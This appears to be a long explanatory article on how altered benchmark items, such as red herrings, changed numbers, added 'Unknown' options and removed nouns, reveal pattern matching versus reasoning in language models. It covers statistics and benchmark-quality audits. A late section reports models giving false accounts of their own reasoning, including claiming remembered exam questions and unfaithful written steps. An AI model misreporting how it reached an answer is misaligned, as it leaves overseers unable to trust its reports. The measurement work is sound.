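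The evidence on confidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In separate conversations, Akimitsu asked the models to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, but did not ask how sure they were of their answers. The models rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier on average, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). A model's rating also poorly predicted whether it would solve the problem.

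The red herring reduced accuracy most on the problems that models had rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 on those rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model's score cannot fall on a problem it never solved even without the red herring. This was the case for 42% of the model-problem pairs rated hardest and 14% of those rated easiest.

The design has no version with a neutral passage of the same length, so it can't separate the effect of misleading content from the effect of added length. Akimitsu also keeps the problems private to prevent contamination, so outsiders have to request the red herrings to judge whether they are irrelevant.

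### Whether newer models are still distracted

On school maths, the effect has largely disappeared for stronger models. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added irrelevant but plausible sentences to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Scores are weighted so that larger additions count more:

| Model | Original problems | With irrelevant sentences |
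|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% |

These sentences may have been easier to dismiss than the no-operation clauses because Golsefid used a language model to reject any addition that might affect the answer. GPT-4o mini lost 21 points in Golsefid's experiment and 38 in the experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues, but the prompts also differed.

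Models mostly do well on logic puzzles that contain irrelevant rules, but results vary. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added such rules to problems that take four steps of deduction. Several open-weight models still solved every problem with 128 extra rules. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with 64 extra rules, so training a model to reason does not guarantee that it can handle irrelevant material.

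The economics exam is the main evidence that the effect persists in more recent models, since it included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7 Max. This may be because a solver can easily tell which numbers matter in a school problem but not in a long economic model. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models become less accurate and write longer reasoning as distracting text becomes more similar to the question. In Akimitsu's experiment, however, the red herring did not measurably change the length of the reasoning, so extra length is not a reliable sign that a model has been distracted. None of these experiments included the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

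### Small changes that alter the answer

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made decisive changes to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of US high school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two versions of each problem, changing as few words as possible. A *simple* change alters the answer but not the method, usually by replacing a number. After a *hard* change, the original method no longer works.

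One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 of these are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must each sit next to the second. There are 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people can be the second presenter, with the two neighbours in either order, so 20 choices meet the condition and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1/12, taking into account that the three people must sit together but not the order in which they present.

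| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The simple versions are a useful control. Their answers also differ from the original answers, so the three reasoning models at the top of the table can't have been reciting memorized answers on most of them. But the annotators were told to make the hard versions require more advanced skills, so even a model that approached every problem afresh would probably do worse on them. Lower scores on the hard versions therefore don't isolate the failure to drop a familiar method.

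Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models to estimate how many errors came from continuing to use the old method. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this. With such small samples, the true shares could be much higher or lower.

They also showed models the original problem and its solution before the altered one. This helped nearly all models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it helped models solve many problems they had previously failed but misled them on others they had previously solved, so the net gain for most models was under five points.

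### Clinical questions that rule out the usual answer

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, built a medical test around the *Einstellung effect*, in which a familiar method keeps people from seeing that a problem needs a different one. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each using at least one of these devices:

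- The stem contains a strong cue for a common diagnosis, along with a fact that rules it out.
- The stem leaves out something essential, so the right choice is to find out more before acting.
- A test result lies near the usual threshold for treatment, but the context means that this threshold does not apply.

In one question, a patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots and raises the risk of bleeding in the brain. According to the question, the patient also has no brain, so such a bleed is impossible. GPT-4o still treated a brain bleed as possible, citing the patient's abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The correct choice was to ask for more of the patient's history.

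Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it. Five other physicians then took the test and averaged 66%. The best models, all from 2024 or early 2025, scored lower even with step-by-step reasoning: DeepSeek-R1 got 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 50%, and o1 got 48%. Because only five physicians took the test, the human average is uncertain by at least ten points in either direction.

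These scores are hard to attribute to inflexible reasoning because the questions have no unaltered versions. A paired design would also ask the models the anticoagulant question about a patient with a brain. If a model recommended checking for a bleed in both versions, it would clearly have failed to use the decisive detail.

The options may also allow a strategy that requires no medical knowledge. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information. If that option were always correct, a solver could score at least 53% by choosing it whenever it appeared, which is slightly higher than the best model's score. The strategy's actual score may be much lower, but a designer should report it.

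On each of 20 questions, most of the physicians chose an answer marked wrong, which raises the possibility that some answer keys are faulty. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of these questions and consistently wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have made the model's answers vary between runs. This may be true of ambiguous questions, but if the key is wrong, a model that consistently chooses the correct option will be marked consistently wrong. Their manual check of the eight questions found no systematic flaws, which is better evidence that the questions are sound.

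More recent results suggest that models still miss some decisive details. Golsefid rewrote school maths problems to rest on an impossible premise. The three larger models, including o4-mini, noticed the flaw in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise mostly calculated an answer. The same models nearly always objected when essential information was missing, so the request for a numerical answer can't fully explain the failure. A model can complete the calculation despite an impossible premise, but not when a number it needs is missing. There are no comparable results for the newest models on the clinical questions or MATH-Perturb.

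### When an extra detail seems relevant

People normally expect a speaker to mention only what matters. The philosopher Paul Grice called this the maxim of relation, which *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarises as the rule to be relevant. A student who reads that five kiwis were small may reasonably suspect that the teacher wants them left out of the count. A student who subtracts them for that reason has misjudged the teacher's intention rather than failed at arithmetic or logic.

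Some no-operation clauses seem more relevant to the question than others. One problem in *GSM-Symbolic* asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The loaves cost $90 and the muffins $30, so the expected answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" presents the donation as a condition of the question, and many people might also take it into account.

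A designer can warn models that some details may not matter. The prompt in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) included the instruction "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". But *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) reports that a similar instruction did not consistently help Llama 2 70B. Accuracy rose by 10% to 12% when the model first extracted the relevant parts of the problem and then solved it using only those parts. This suggests that Llama 2 could often identify irrelevant sentences but did not do so while solving the problem, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the designer's intention.

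Another safeguard is to write a neutral version of each misleading addition. Qu and Gomes (2026) did this in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, where they rebuilt the no-operation problems because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released theirs. They paired each misleading clause with a harmless one that used the same numbers, and made the two problems equally long. If a model solves only the harmless version, the meaning of the misleading clause probably caused the failure, rather than the extra number or length.

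Qu and Gomes examined 346 such cases in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. They copied the model's internal representation of the harmless problem into its run on the misleading one. Doing this in the first 22 layers fully restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Other experiments linked the layers in between to choosing which operations to perform. The errors therefore came from choosing the wrong operations, not from faulty arithmetic. This doesn't settle the objection, however, because a person who thought that small kiwis didn't count would also choose to subtract them.

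The best check is to give the altered problem to people who have not seen the original and keep it only if nearly all of them give the original answer. A designer can also remove the ambiguity by asking how many kiwis Oliver has "of any size". Finally, the designer can pair each problem that contains an irrelevant detail with a version in which a similar detail changes the answer. If Oliver throws away five rotten kiwis instead of picking five small ones, the answer really is 185. A model that always subtracts the five, or always ignores them, would get only one of the two versions right.

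## What a lower score on an altered item shows

Models usually score lower on altered items than on the originals, and several of the researchers who ran these experiments concluded that the models had been matching patterns instead of reasoning. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The alteration leaves the required reasoning unchanged.
2. A model that reasons would therefore score the same on both versions.
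3. The model's score fell.
4. So the model was matching patterns.

The argument is most convincing when the model reliably solves the original item. Suppose a model asked to divide 36 by 4 picks 9 in all ten runs, but picks 8 whenever the designer replaces 9 with an option saying that none of the others is correct. Both versions require the same calculation, so an ability to divide 36 by 4 would not explain why the model picks 8. Familiarity with the original question would explain both results.

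A lower score on an altered item is evidence of pattern matching, but it isn't proof. It supports that conclusion only to the extent that pattern matching makes a lower score more likely than reasoning does. Suppose the two explanations seem equally likely at first, and scores would fall for 90% of models that match patterns and 10% of models that reason. A lower score then raises the odds of pattern matching to 9:1. If the altered format is so awkward that 60% of reasoning models would also do worse, the odds are only 3:2. A good control makes it less likely that a reasoning model's score would also fall.

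### Whether the required reasoning stays the same

Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" changes the task from recognising the right option to rejecting all the wrong ones. A doctor who always ranks the best treatment first, but wrongly accepts any given unsuitable treatment 10% of the time, would get every original item right. Once the best treatment is removed, the doctor has to reject all three remaining treatments. If the errors were independent, the same doctor with the same knowledge would do this 73% of the time (0.9³), or 39% of the time with nine wrong treatments.

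This matters less in mathematics, where a solver can usually calculate the answer before reading the options.

Human test-takers can show whether an alteration makes items harder. The researcher gives the original items to one random group and the altered versions to another, so that nobody can reuse an earlier answer. If the scores of people who know the subject fall as much as the models' scores do, the drop is poor evidence of a weakness specific to models. People's scores fall a lot when "none of the above" is the correct answer, but LogiHard's volunteers scored only 4.5 points lower on its compound items.

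### Whether a reasoning model would score the same

Adding an option can change how a model answers even if the correct answer stays the same. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. The problems came from FLD, a set of computer-generated puzzles, and FOLIO, a set that people wrote in everyday language. Every problem had a definite answer, but accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points when they added "Unknown" as a third option.

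| Model | Problems | True or false only | With "Unknown" added | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

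When "Unknown" was replaced with a meaningless option, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often, with differences of at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues argue that the extra option can trigger these abstentions, rather than uncertainty. When they removed the option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. But guessing between true and false would get 50% right on average, so by the formula for q in the first section, the models knew the answer to only about 32% of these problems.

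The same figures suggest that lost guesses account for about half of the fall. The models abstained on 34.5% of all problems and could have got 66% of those right, or roughly 23 points of accuracy. About 11 of these points were answers the models knew, and 12 were lucky guesses that would have counted as correct on a two-option test. The models were also selective, choosing "Unknown" for 85.1% of a separate set of problems where it was correct. The extra option suppresses answers that models know, but less often than the headline figure suggests.

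Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, which fits the earlier finding that a "none of the above" option barely lowers accuracy when it is the wrong answer. The objection is therefore serious for true/false tests but weaker for most benchmarks that alter options.

An alteration can also push a model towards one answer regardless of the item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from MNLI, an older test in which a model decides whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. GPT-4o then gave its most common answer to 65% of the items, up from 38%, and its accuracy fell by 28.2 points. To correct for this preference, the researchers took the score the model gave to each answer, subtracted that answer's average over all items, and picked the highest result. With the correction,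 accuracy fell by 20.9 points, so about a quarter of the original fall came from a general preference for one answer.

The control for such effects is a *format-matched alteration*, which changes the item's appearance in the same way but leaves the original key correct. The untrue "Both X and Y" pairs in MMLU-Pro+ serve this purpose, as does a none-option that replaces a distractor. The researcher subtracts the drop in score on these items from the drop on the items of interest. A clean match can be hard to find. For example, Eltahir and colleagues tested their pooled format with an unrelated pool, but this also removed the tempting distractors, which made the task easier.

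### Whether the score really fell

Models often answer the same question differently between runs, so a score can fall even if the alteration has no effect. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions with images, tested five models five times each on the same 210 questions. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 89.4% ± 1.7, o3 averaged 79.6% ± 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 54.7% ± 4.2.

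The paper does not define the ± figures. If these are standard deviations, a second run of o3 on the unchanged questions would score at least five points lower than the first about 19% of the time. If they are 95% ranges, this would happen about 4% of the time. The five models ranked in the same order in every run, but a paired comparison often has to detect a difference much smaller than the gap between two models.

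The simplest control is to run the original items again. If 8 of 100 answers change from right to wrong on the repeated originals, and 12 do on the altered versions, the alteration probably accounts for about 4 of the 12.

*McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, estimates how easily chance could produce a given result. It ignores the items that a model got right both times or wrong both times. Let b be the number of losses (right, then wrong) and c the number of gains (wrong, then right). If the alteration makes no difference, each changed item is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. When b and c differ, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

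$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

DeepSeek-R1's loss in the JAMA Network Open study was a net six of 68 medical questions, or 8.8 points. Several combinations of losses and gains would produce the same figure:

| Losses | Gains | Net loss | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.18 |

With six losses and no gains, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. With seven losses and one gain, it is 2 × (1 + 8)/256 = 0.070. Only the first result is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, although accuracy falls by the same amount in both. Researchers should therefore publish the number of losses and the number of gains, not just the two averages.

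A low p-value does not mean that an effect is large. The 1.2-point fall that Ling and colleagues found on four-option questions is very unlikely to be chance, with a p of about 0.0003, because it comes from 5,965 pairs. For large samples, the test uses the statistic

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

which was 13.1 here. Working backwards, around 390 answers must have changed, and losses outnumbered gains by only about 70.

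Chance can also mislead a researcher who keeps only the items that a model has solved. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 items and guesses the other 40 correctly half the time. After one run, the researcher keeps about 80 items, including about 20 lucky guesses. If the model answers these 80 items again, it will get about ten of the guessed items wrong and score about 87.5%, a drop of 12.5 points from a perfect score even though no item was altered.

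Keeping only the items that the model solves in all three runs reduces this apparent fall to about four points. Kim and Jung required three correct runs in their correct-conditioned analysis, which removes most of the problem. A fourth run on the original items would measure the remaining fall.

### Whether pattern matching explains the fall

A lower score that remains after all these checks can still have several explanations. The model may have been unable to work out the answer to the original item and found the key by elimination, so it helps to separately analyse the items it reliably solves. "Pattern matching" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the model memorised a particular item or that it relies on a shortcut that also works on new items.

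Talman and Chatzikyriakidis designed their experiment to separate memorisation from shortcuts. They measured how much of its above-chance accuracy a model keeps after an alteration,

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c},$$

where c is the guessing floor. With the nouns gone, models that answered without written reasoning kept 36% to 72% on MNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a similar test whose authors had asked people to write claims that would fool a model.

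Memorisation could explain why MNLI scores held up better, because MNLI is old and widely copied. Shortcuts could also explain it, because the crowd workers who wrote MNLI's claims often used words such as "not" and "never" to contradict a text, and these words remain when the nouns are removed.

To decide between the two, the researchers built 368 new items using texts from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, which none of the eight models could have seen in training. Two other models wrote claims about these texts, following MNLI's instructions for 168 items and avoiding its best-known cues for another 148. The remaining 52 items paired sentences from two versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only the items where everyone chose the intended label.

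| What the models saw | New items in MNLI's style | New items without its cues |
|---|---|---|
| Complete sentences | 98–100% correct | 93–98% correct |
| Nouns removed | Kept 50–75% of above-chance accuracy | Kept 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs left | Kept 42–59% | Kept 62–74% |

The models cannot have memorised the new items, yet all eight kept more of their accuracy on those in MNLI's style when the nouns were missing. The advantage reversed when the researchers removed the small words that carry the cues. This is strong evidence that the models use shortcuts. The researchers also compared items whose source text appeared in a public training collection with items whose source text did not. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, where chance alone would produce about four, and the differences went in both directions.

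Most of the new items had a label from only one volunteer. The claims without cues were also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. The result doesn't rule out that some models had memorised parts of MNLI itself.

The first row of the table shows that the models correctly answered at least 93% of the complete items that lacked these cues, so they could usually draw the inference without them. They still relied on the cues when other information was missing. A lower score after a cue is removed therefore shows that the original score partly depended on the cue, but not that the model is unable to reason without it.

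Unseen items are the most direct control for memorisation. The designer writes new questions in the style of the old benchmark, alters them in the same way and compares how far scores fall on the two sets. If scores fall nearly as much on the new items as on the old ones, as they did in the none-option experiment by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, memorised answers can't be the main cause of the drop.

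### When the score does not fall

Like a lower score, a stable score can be weak evidence about whether a model is reasoning. Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) changed the numbers in 159 problems from *GeoLaux*, a collection of geometry problems from Chinese high school entrance exams, but kept the geometric relationships. The five models tested did about as well as before, with small changes in both directions. At most 2.5% of the responses gave the answer to the original problem. Fu and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the models were reasoning and had not memorised the answers.

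The results make memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning, because a model can apply a familiar method to new numbers. In the published example, a diameter AB crosses a chord at E, with AE = 5 and BE = 1. The altered version doubles both lengths. This makes the whole figure twice as large, so the answer changes from 3 + √2 to 6 + 2√2, and the wrong options double too. A model that remembered the original answer could double it. A change that requires a different method, as in the hard versions of MATH-Perturb, would better test whether the model works out its approach afresh.

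A test of this size could also miss a modest effect. If 16 of the 159 results changed between versions, the margin of error on the difference in scores would be about five percentage points.

Some scores stay well above chance after an alteration removes information that a solver should need. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, probably because they had learned many of the facts in training. When Dang and colleagues removed the images from their exam questions, five models still averaged 51.5%, compared with about 26% for guessing. The models mostly eliminated implausible options or used general knowledge of the subject. In both cases, the remaining score is better evidence of how little the questions depended on the missing material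 than of how the models reason.

### Examining the reasoning itself

A score alone can have many explanations, so Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to examine the written steps too. Their May 2026 guide sorts the evidence for reasoning into three levels. Level 0 reports only whether the final answers are correct. Level 1 adds the written reasoning but doesn't test it, and Level 2 checks whether each step is valid. If a benchmark doesn't let researchers check the steps, they recommend that its designers describe it as a test of task performance, not as strong evidence of reasoning.

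At Level 2, a benchmark can report the average share of valid steps and the share of solutions in which every step is valid. A ten-step solution with one invalid step scores 90% on the first measure and zero on the second. The second measure is more relevant to the argument about shortcuts, because a single unjustified step may be where a model jumped to a familiar answer.

Fu and colleagues used this kind of measure on all their geometry problems. They had o4-mini check every step of each solution against a reference solution, without penalising valid alternative methods.

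| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and every step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 77.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.8% | 13.4% |
| Claude 4.5, reasoning off | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 6.7% |

Most of the correct answers from GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 came from solutions with at least one faulty step. But about a third of the problems are proofs, which state the conclusion in advance, and models sometimes invented steps to reach it. Correct answers with flawed solutions were also more common in multiple-choice problems, partly because models can guess.

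The checker's errors matter too. It agreed with human reviewers on 97.2% of steps, but if most of its errors were false alarms, a flawless six-step solution would pass only about 84% of the time. That alone could explain the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the much larger gaps for the last three models.

A more basic difficulty is that the written steps may be valid but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the information the model relied on. They cite experiments in which an answer could stay the same after researchers shortened the reasoning, paraphrased it or inserted errors. They see this as a reason to measure and improve faithfulness rather than give up on written reasoning. They also point out that a hint can influence an answer through the written steps even if the model never mentions the hint.

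Asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable alternative. When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had chosen "Unknown", the models said in at least 94.6% of cases that the problem itself had no definite answer, although every problem had one. Without the images, Gemini 3 Pro claimed to remember 253 of the questions in *VMMU* from past exams. Dang and colleagues could match only 56 of them to the original exams, and the model answered 54% of the 253 correctly.

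Researchers can also read too much into a model's reasoning steps. Ling and colleagues argue that the reasoning often preserves the correct answer even when the model finally chooses "Unknown". They used a separate language model to classify the reasoning in these cases. It labeled 40.6% as supporting the correct answer and 37.4% as supporting the wrong one, a difference small enough to be chance. The runs without the "Unknown" option are better evidence that models knew some of the answers.

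Nwadike and colleagues propose testing faithfulness by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. In the jacket item, a model might write that the price first rises from £80 to £100 and then falls by 25% to £75. A researcher could change the £100 to £120 and let the model continue. If the model uses that step, it should now answer £90. The *intervention faithfulness rate* is the share of such changes that have the expected effect, averaged over N problems:

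$$\mathrm{IFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{i \in I_j} f_{j,i}.$$

Here I_j is the set of changes made to problem j, and f is 1 if the answer changes as expected and 0 otherwise.

This measure doesn't distinguish a model that ignores its written steps from one that reads the £120, notices the mistake and corrects it. Both would still answer £75 and count as unfaithful, although a test of reassessment should reward the second. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to record explicit corrections separately, or change the £80 in the question along with the steps so that there is no error to correct.

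## Difficulty, validity and how to build a sound item set

An alteration can easily make an item harder by introducing a flaw. If the altered item has two correct options or a wrong answer key, scores fall just as they would from poor reasoning. A designer therefore has to show that the altered items are sound before drawing conclusions from the scores.

### Where an item's difficulty comes from

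*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but only 53.4% gave evidence that they measured it, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

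The jacket item, in which an £80 price rises by 25% and then falls by 25%, can be difficult for four reasons:

- The solver takes both percentages of the original price and chooses £80.
- The stem asks "What did the jacket cost?" without specifying when.
- The answer sheet lists £80 as the key instead of £75.
- The options are compound statements such as "Not I and not IV", which the solver misreads.

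Only the first kind of difficulty tests the ability to work with percentages. The last is an example of what *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) calls *construct misalignment*, in which an item requires skills outside the intended ability. Compound options are appropriate if the benchmark is meant to test logical vocabulary, but not if it is meant to test percentages.

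### What wrong keys do to a score

The clinician who checked Bedi and colleagues' 100 altered medical questions rejected 32 of them. If all 100 had stayed in the test, a perfect solver would have scored 100% on the originals and 68% on the altered versions, even though its ability was the same.

More generally, suppose a share m of the altered items has a wrong key. If a solver gets a share s of the sound items right and chooses the wrongly keyed option on a share w of the others, its score is

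$$\text{observed score} = (1-m)s + mw.$$

The perfect solver has s = 1 and w = 0. A solver that always picks the none-option has s = 1 and w = 1 on these questions, so it would score 100% without reading them. Adding 32 points to every score would not fix the test, because w differs between solvers.

Wrong answer keys can also make the gap between models look smaller than it is. Suppose 10% of items are miskeyed. A strong model that gets 98% of the correctly keyed items right and never picks a wrong key scores 88.2%. A weaker model that gets 80% of the correctly keyed items right and picks the wrong key on half of the miskeyed ones scores 77%. The gap shrinks from 18 points to about 11.

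### Checking benchmarks against exam-writing rules

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as judges to find three kinds of fault in test items, including contamination and shortcuts. It checks for contamination by searching the web for an exact or nearly exact copy of the item. To check for shortcuts, it has three models answer without the stem and then guess the question. It reports a shortcut if the models choose the key but guess a different question from the real one. This separates answers based on superficial cues from those based on reasonable inferences about the missing stem.

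For writing errors, the judges apply a 19-rule rubric that Tarrant and co-workers used in 2006 to assess nursing exams. Each rule has its own prompt with a definition and six examples. The rules fall roughly into four groups:

| Purpose | Rules |
|---|---|
| Clear questions | Focus the stem on one problem; state the whole problem in the stem; use clear language; leave out unnecessary information; avoid negative stems; avoid blanks to fill in; avoid vague terms such as "often" |
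| Sound options | Have exactly one best answer; make every distractor plausible |
| No giveaways | Make the grammar of all options fit the stem; don't repeat words from the stem in the key; avoid logical cues; avoid a key that combines elements of the distractors; keep options equally long; avoid absolute terms |
| Simple format | Put numbers in ascending order; avoid "all of the above"; avoid "none of the above"; avoid combined options such as "A and B only" |

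Many altered items break these rules on purpose. The rules forbid none-options and combined options such as "Both X and Y are correct." Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a none-option can be legitimate in a test of abstention, but their audit applies all 19 rules. A designer of altered items should decide in advance which rules the test has to break, and follow the rest.

To check the judges, the researchers compared 23 models with 8,042 human judgments. The table shows the results for the best language models and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

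| Fault | Judge | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | GPT-5 with Google search | 71% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors in benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0.53 |
| Writing errors in student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.33 |

The 86% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because errors were so rare in the student exams that a judge who never reported one would have agreed with people 93% of the time. An older tool that combines fixed rules with a language model did better on these exams, with a kappa of 0.48. The published figures imply that about two thirds of Gemini's error reports were right on benchmark items, but fewer than a third were right on exam items. The judges are therefore more useful for choosing which items a person should read than for deciding which to delete.

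### The audit of twelve benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues audited up to 1,000 items per benchmark, using the most reliable judge for each rule. They followed a convention from education research and treated items with two or more writing errors as unacceptable.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the items | Found online | Shortcuts | Two or more writing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Exam writers | 24% | 21% | 25% |
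| ARC | Exam writers | 38% | 6% | 43% |
| AQuA | Exam writers | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| MMLU | Exam writers | 45% | 9% | 64% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts with models | 6% | 10% | 77% |
| OpenBookQA | Crowd workers | 4% | 21% | 90% |
| PIQA | Crowd workers | 5% | 20% | 92% |
| SocialIQA | Crowd workers | 0% | 23% | 95% |
| CommonsenseQA | Crowd workers | 6% | 4% | 96% |
| QASC | Crowd workers | 6% | 4% | 97% |
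| TruthfulQA | The benchmark's authors | 47% | 6% | 97% |
| HellaSwag | A model | 0% | 14% | 100% |

The average HellaSwag item broke about eight of the 19 item-writing rules. Items from student exams had fewer writing errors but were often online, partly because study sites copy them. On TruthfulQA, models chose the correct answer without seeing the question on 83% of items. On most of these, they had also worked out what the question was, so only 6% counted as shortcuts.

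Ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 84% on the rest. Scores were lower on the badly written items in all eleven benchmarks that had both kinds. However, this isn't a paired comparison, and the badly written items may also have been harder for other reasons.

The evidence on contamination is weaker than the paper suggests. Average accuracy was 78% on items found online and 76% on the others, a difference the paper compares to the effect of memorisation. But in eight of the twelve benchmarks, accuracy was lower on the online items. The average depends heavily on a few benchmarks, including SocialIQA, where almost no items were online.

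Removing contaminated items or items with shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.927, compared with 0.986 after removing the same number of items at random. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge for seven of the 19 rules. If it tends to rate questions as clear when it can answer them, the filter would have favoured it.

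### Repairs that added new faults

The audit also compared repaired benchmarks with their originals. The ten models' average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, which was designed to be harder. But the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. For example, in a question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the key is "zero", but one of the added distractors, "does not change", means the same thing.

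Wang and colleagues had removed over 2,000 correct options from the distractors, so this result suggests their check missed many more. If models chose evenly between two correct options, the rise from 10% to 22% would account for about six points, or more than a third, of the fall in accuracy.

The 22% is probably too high. If it were right, a perfect solver that chose evenly between equally correct options would score 89% on MMLU-Pro, but Claude Fable 5.1 has scored 92.38%. Either the judge reported too many second answers, or models can often pick the published key from among the correct options, from memory or from its style. The increase between the two benchmarks is more reliable than the 22% figure, because the same judge examined both.

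GoldenSwag, a repaired version of HellaSwag, reduced the share of items with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between stem and options rose from 68% to 79%. Asking models to fix listed errors didn't work well either. When Balepur and colleagues gave three models the TruthfulQA items with a list of each item's writing errors, the share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, and the models added a new error to more than half of the items.

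Each repair improved the property its designers measured but damaged another that they hadn't measured. Designers should therefore repeat every check after changing an item, including the checks the original passed.

### Looking for faults in a model's probabilities

In August 2026, Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tried a cheaper approach that uses the probabilities a model assigns to the options. They tested three small open-weight models on 1,000 items each from MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. For each item, they recorded the probability of the model's chosen option and how evenly the rest of the probability was spread:

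$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2(k-1)}\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

Here k is the number of options, and the p values are the probabilities of the options the model did not choose, rescaled to add up to one. If a model gives 70% to its choice and 10% to each of three others, H is 1. If the others get 28%, 1% and 1%, H is about 0.27, because one of them has nearly all the remaining probability.

These measures describe a benchmark as a whole but can't identify bad items. An item's H for one model had almost no correlation with its H for another, so a distractor that works on one model may not work on another.

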